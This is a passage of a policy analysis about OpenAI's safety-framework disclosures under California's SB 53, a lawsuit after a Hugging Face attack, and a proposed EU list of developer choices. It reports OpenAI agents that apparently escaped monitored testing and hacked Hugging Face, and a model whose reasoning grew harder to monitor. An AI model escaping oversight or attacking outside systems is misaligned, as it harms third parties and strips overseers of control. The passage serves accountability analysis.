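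When Fortune asked about the allegation, OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It said the model had gone through its full testing and governance process without showing long-range autonomy, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier and less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

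The card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But it passed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's own simulated networks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested better long-horizon autonomy. US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.

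OpenAI treated two uncertain abilities in opposite ways, which is the weakest point in its case. It could not rule out High capability in cybersecurity, so it assumed that the model had it. It lacked a robust way to measure long-range autonomy, but it took the absence of clear evidence as enough to conclude that the safeguards were not required. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, its own interpretation of the framework would have required them. Outsiders can make this criticism from the published documents, but only OpenAI has the evidence that might answer it.

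There has been no public ruling on the allegation. In February, the California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The dispute resumed after two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Johnston also thought they had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but conceded that the threshold's wording made this uncertain. One route to the threshold requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold.

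In September the Midas Project made a second allegation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

California sued OpenAI on 15 November over the Hugging Face attack. On its first page, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement.

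### Self-grading or accountability?

Critics can reasonably call the GPT-5.3-Codex case self-grading, because OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests, interpreted the scores and, when the rule's meaning was questioned, decided what it had meant. A developer can also change the rules before the next model. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. It recommends measurable thresholds and wants OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group.

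The main reply is that when a company publishes its grades, it also publishes statements that others can use against it. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had disclosed the High rating, the limits of its monitoring and its interpretation of the framework. OpenAI had also argued that the need for safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, which made it harder to deny that a more autonomous model would need them. Johnston used this argument in July. In their complaint, California's lawyers similarly contrast OpenAI's assurances that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight with its failure to notice that its agents had escaped.

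This reply is convincing for factual statements, such as whether a company monitors its models or ran a particular test, but much less so for judgements. OpenAI had not said what score would show long-range autonomy, so no score could prove its conclusion wrong. The company could be held to that conclusion only after a dangerous incident, and even then only for later models.

Accountability can also make developers less candid. SB 53 penalises false statements but does not require precise ones, so a cautious lawyer might prefer vague statements to specific ones. OpenAI's admission about its monitoring was useful to readers but was also the best evidence its critics had, and a company that expected to be sued might leave such a sentence out of its next card. Developers can also avoid some scrutiny by reinterpreting their rules. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material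 change to its framework, but the developer can argue that it has only clarified the existing text.

Disclosure to regulators does not solve this problem for the public, because watchdog groups cannot compare a framework with a report they are not allowed to read. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on information that companies share privately.

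### A public list of choices

Martino Lena (2026) proposes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make a choice that science alone cannot settle. Developers would state what they chose at each point and why, which would make their judgements easier to see. The Office would not tell them what to choose, but it could compare their answers and ask a developer with unusual ones to explain them.

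Martino Lena notes, as one example, that OpenAI counts refusals as successes in tests of dangerous abilities, assuming that the model could have answered. SecureBio left refusals out of its virology scores. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 48 of the others correctly, it scores 68% by OpenAI's method and 60% by SecureBio's. OpenAI's method is more cautious for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, but a reader who does not know about it could mistake a difference in counting for a difference in ability.

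OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is another example. The company reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests could show how much harder monitoring had become, but they could not settle how much reduced monitorability the company should accept.

The proposal fits the EU's Code of Practice fairly well, because the Code already calls for developers to justify their criteria for acceptable risk. But it lets them decide which other choices to mention, and a fixed list would reduce that freedom. The public would benefit only if the AI Office published the developers' answers as well as the list. Developers might also answer with standard phrases.

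A list of choices would not show whether the answers were true, so it could only complement outside audits. But it could expose inconsistencies that no single test result reveals. If the list had included a question about how a developer treats abilities it cannot reliably measure, OpenAI would have had to give its answers for cybersecurity and long-range autonomy side by side and explain why they differed.
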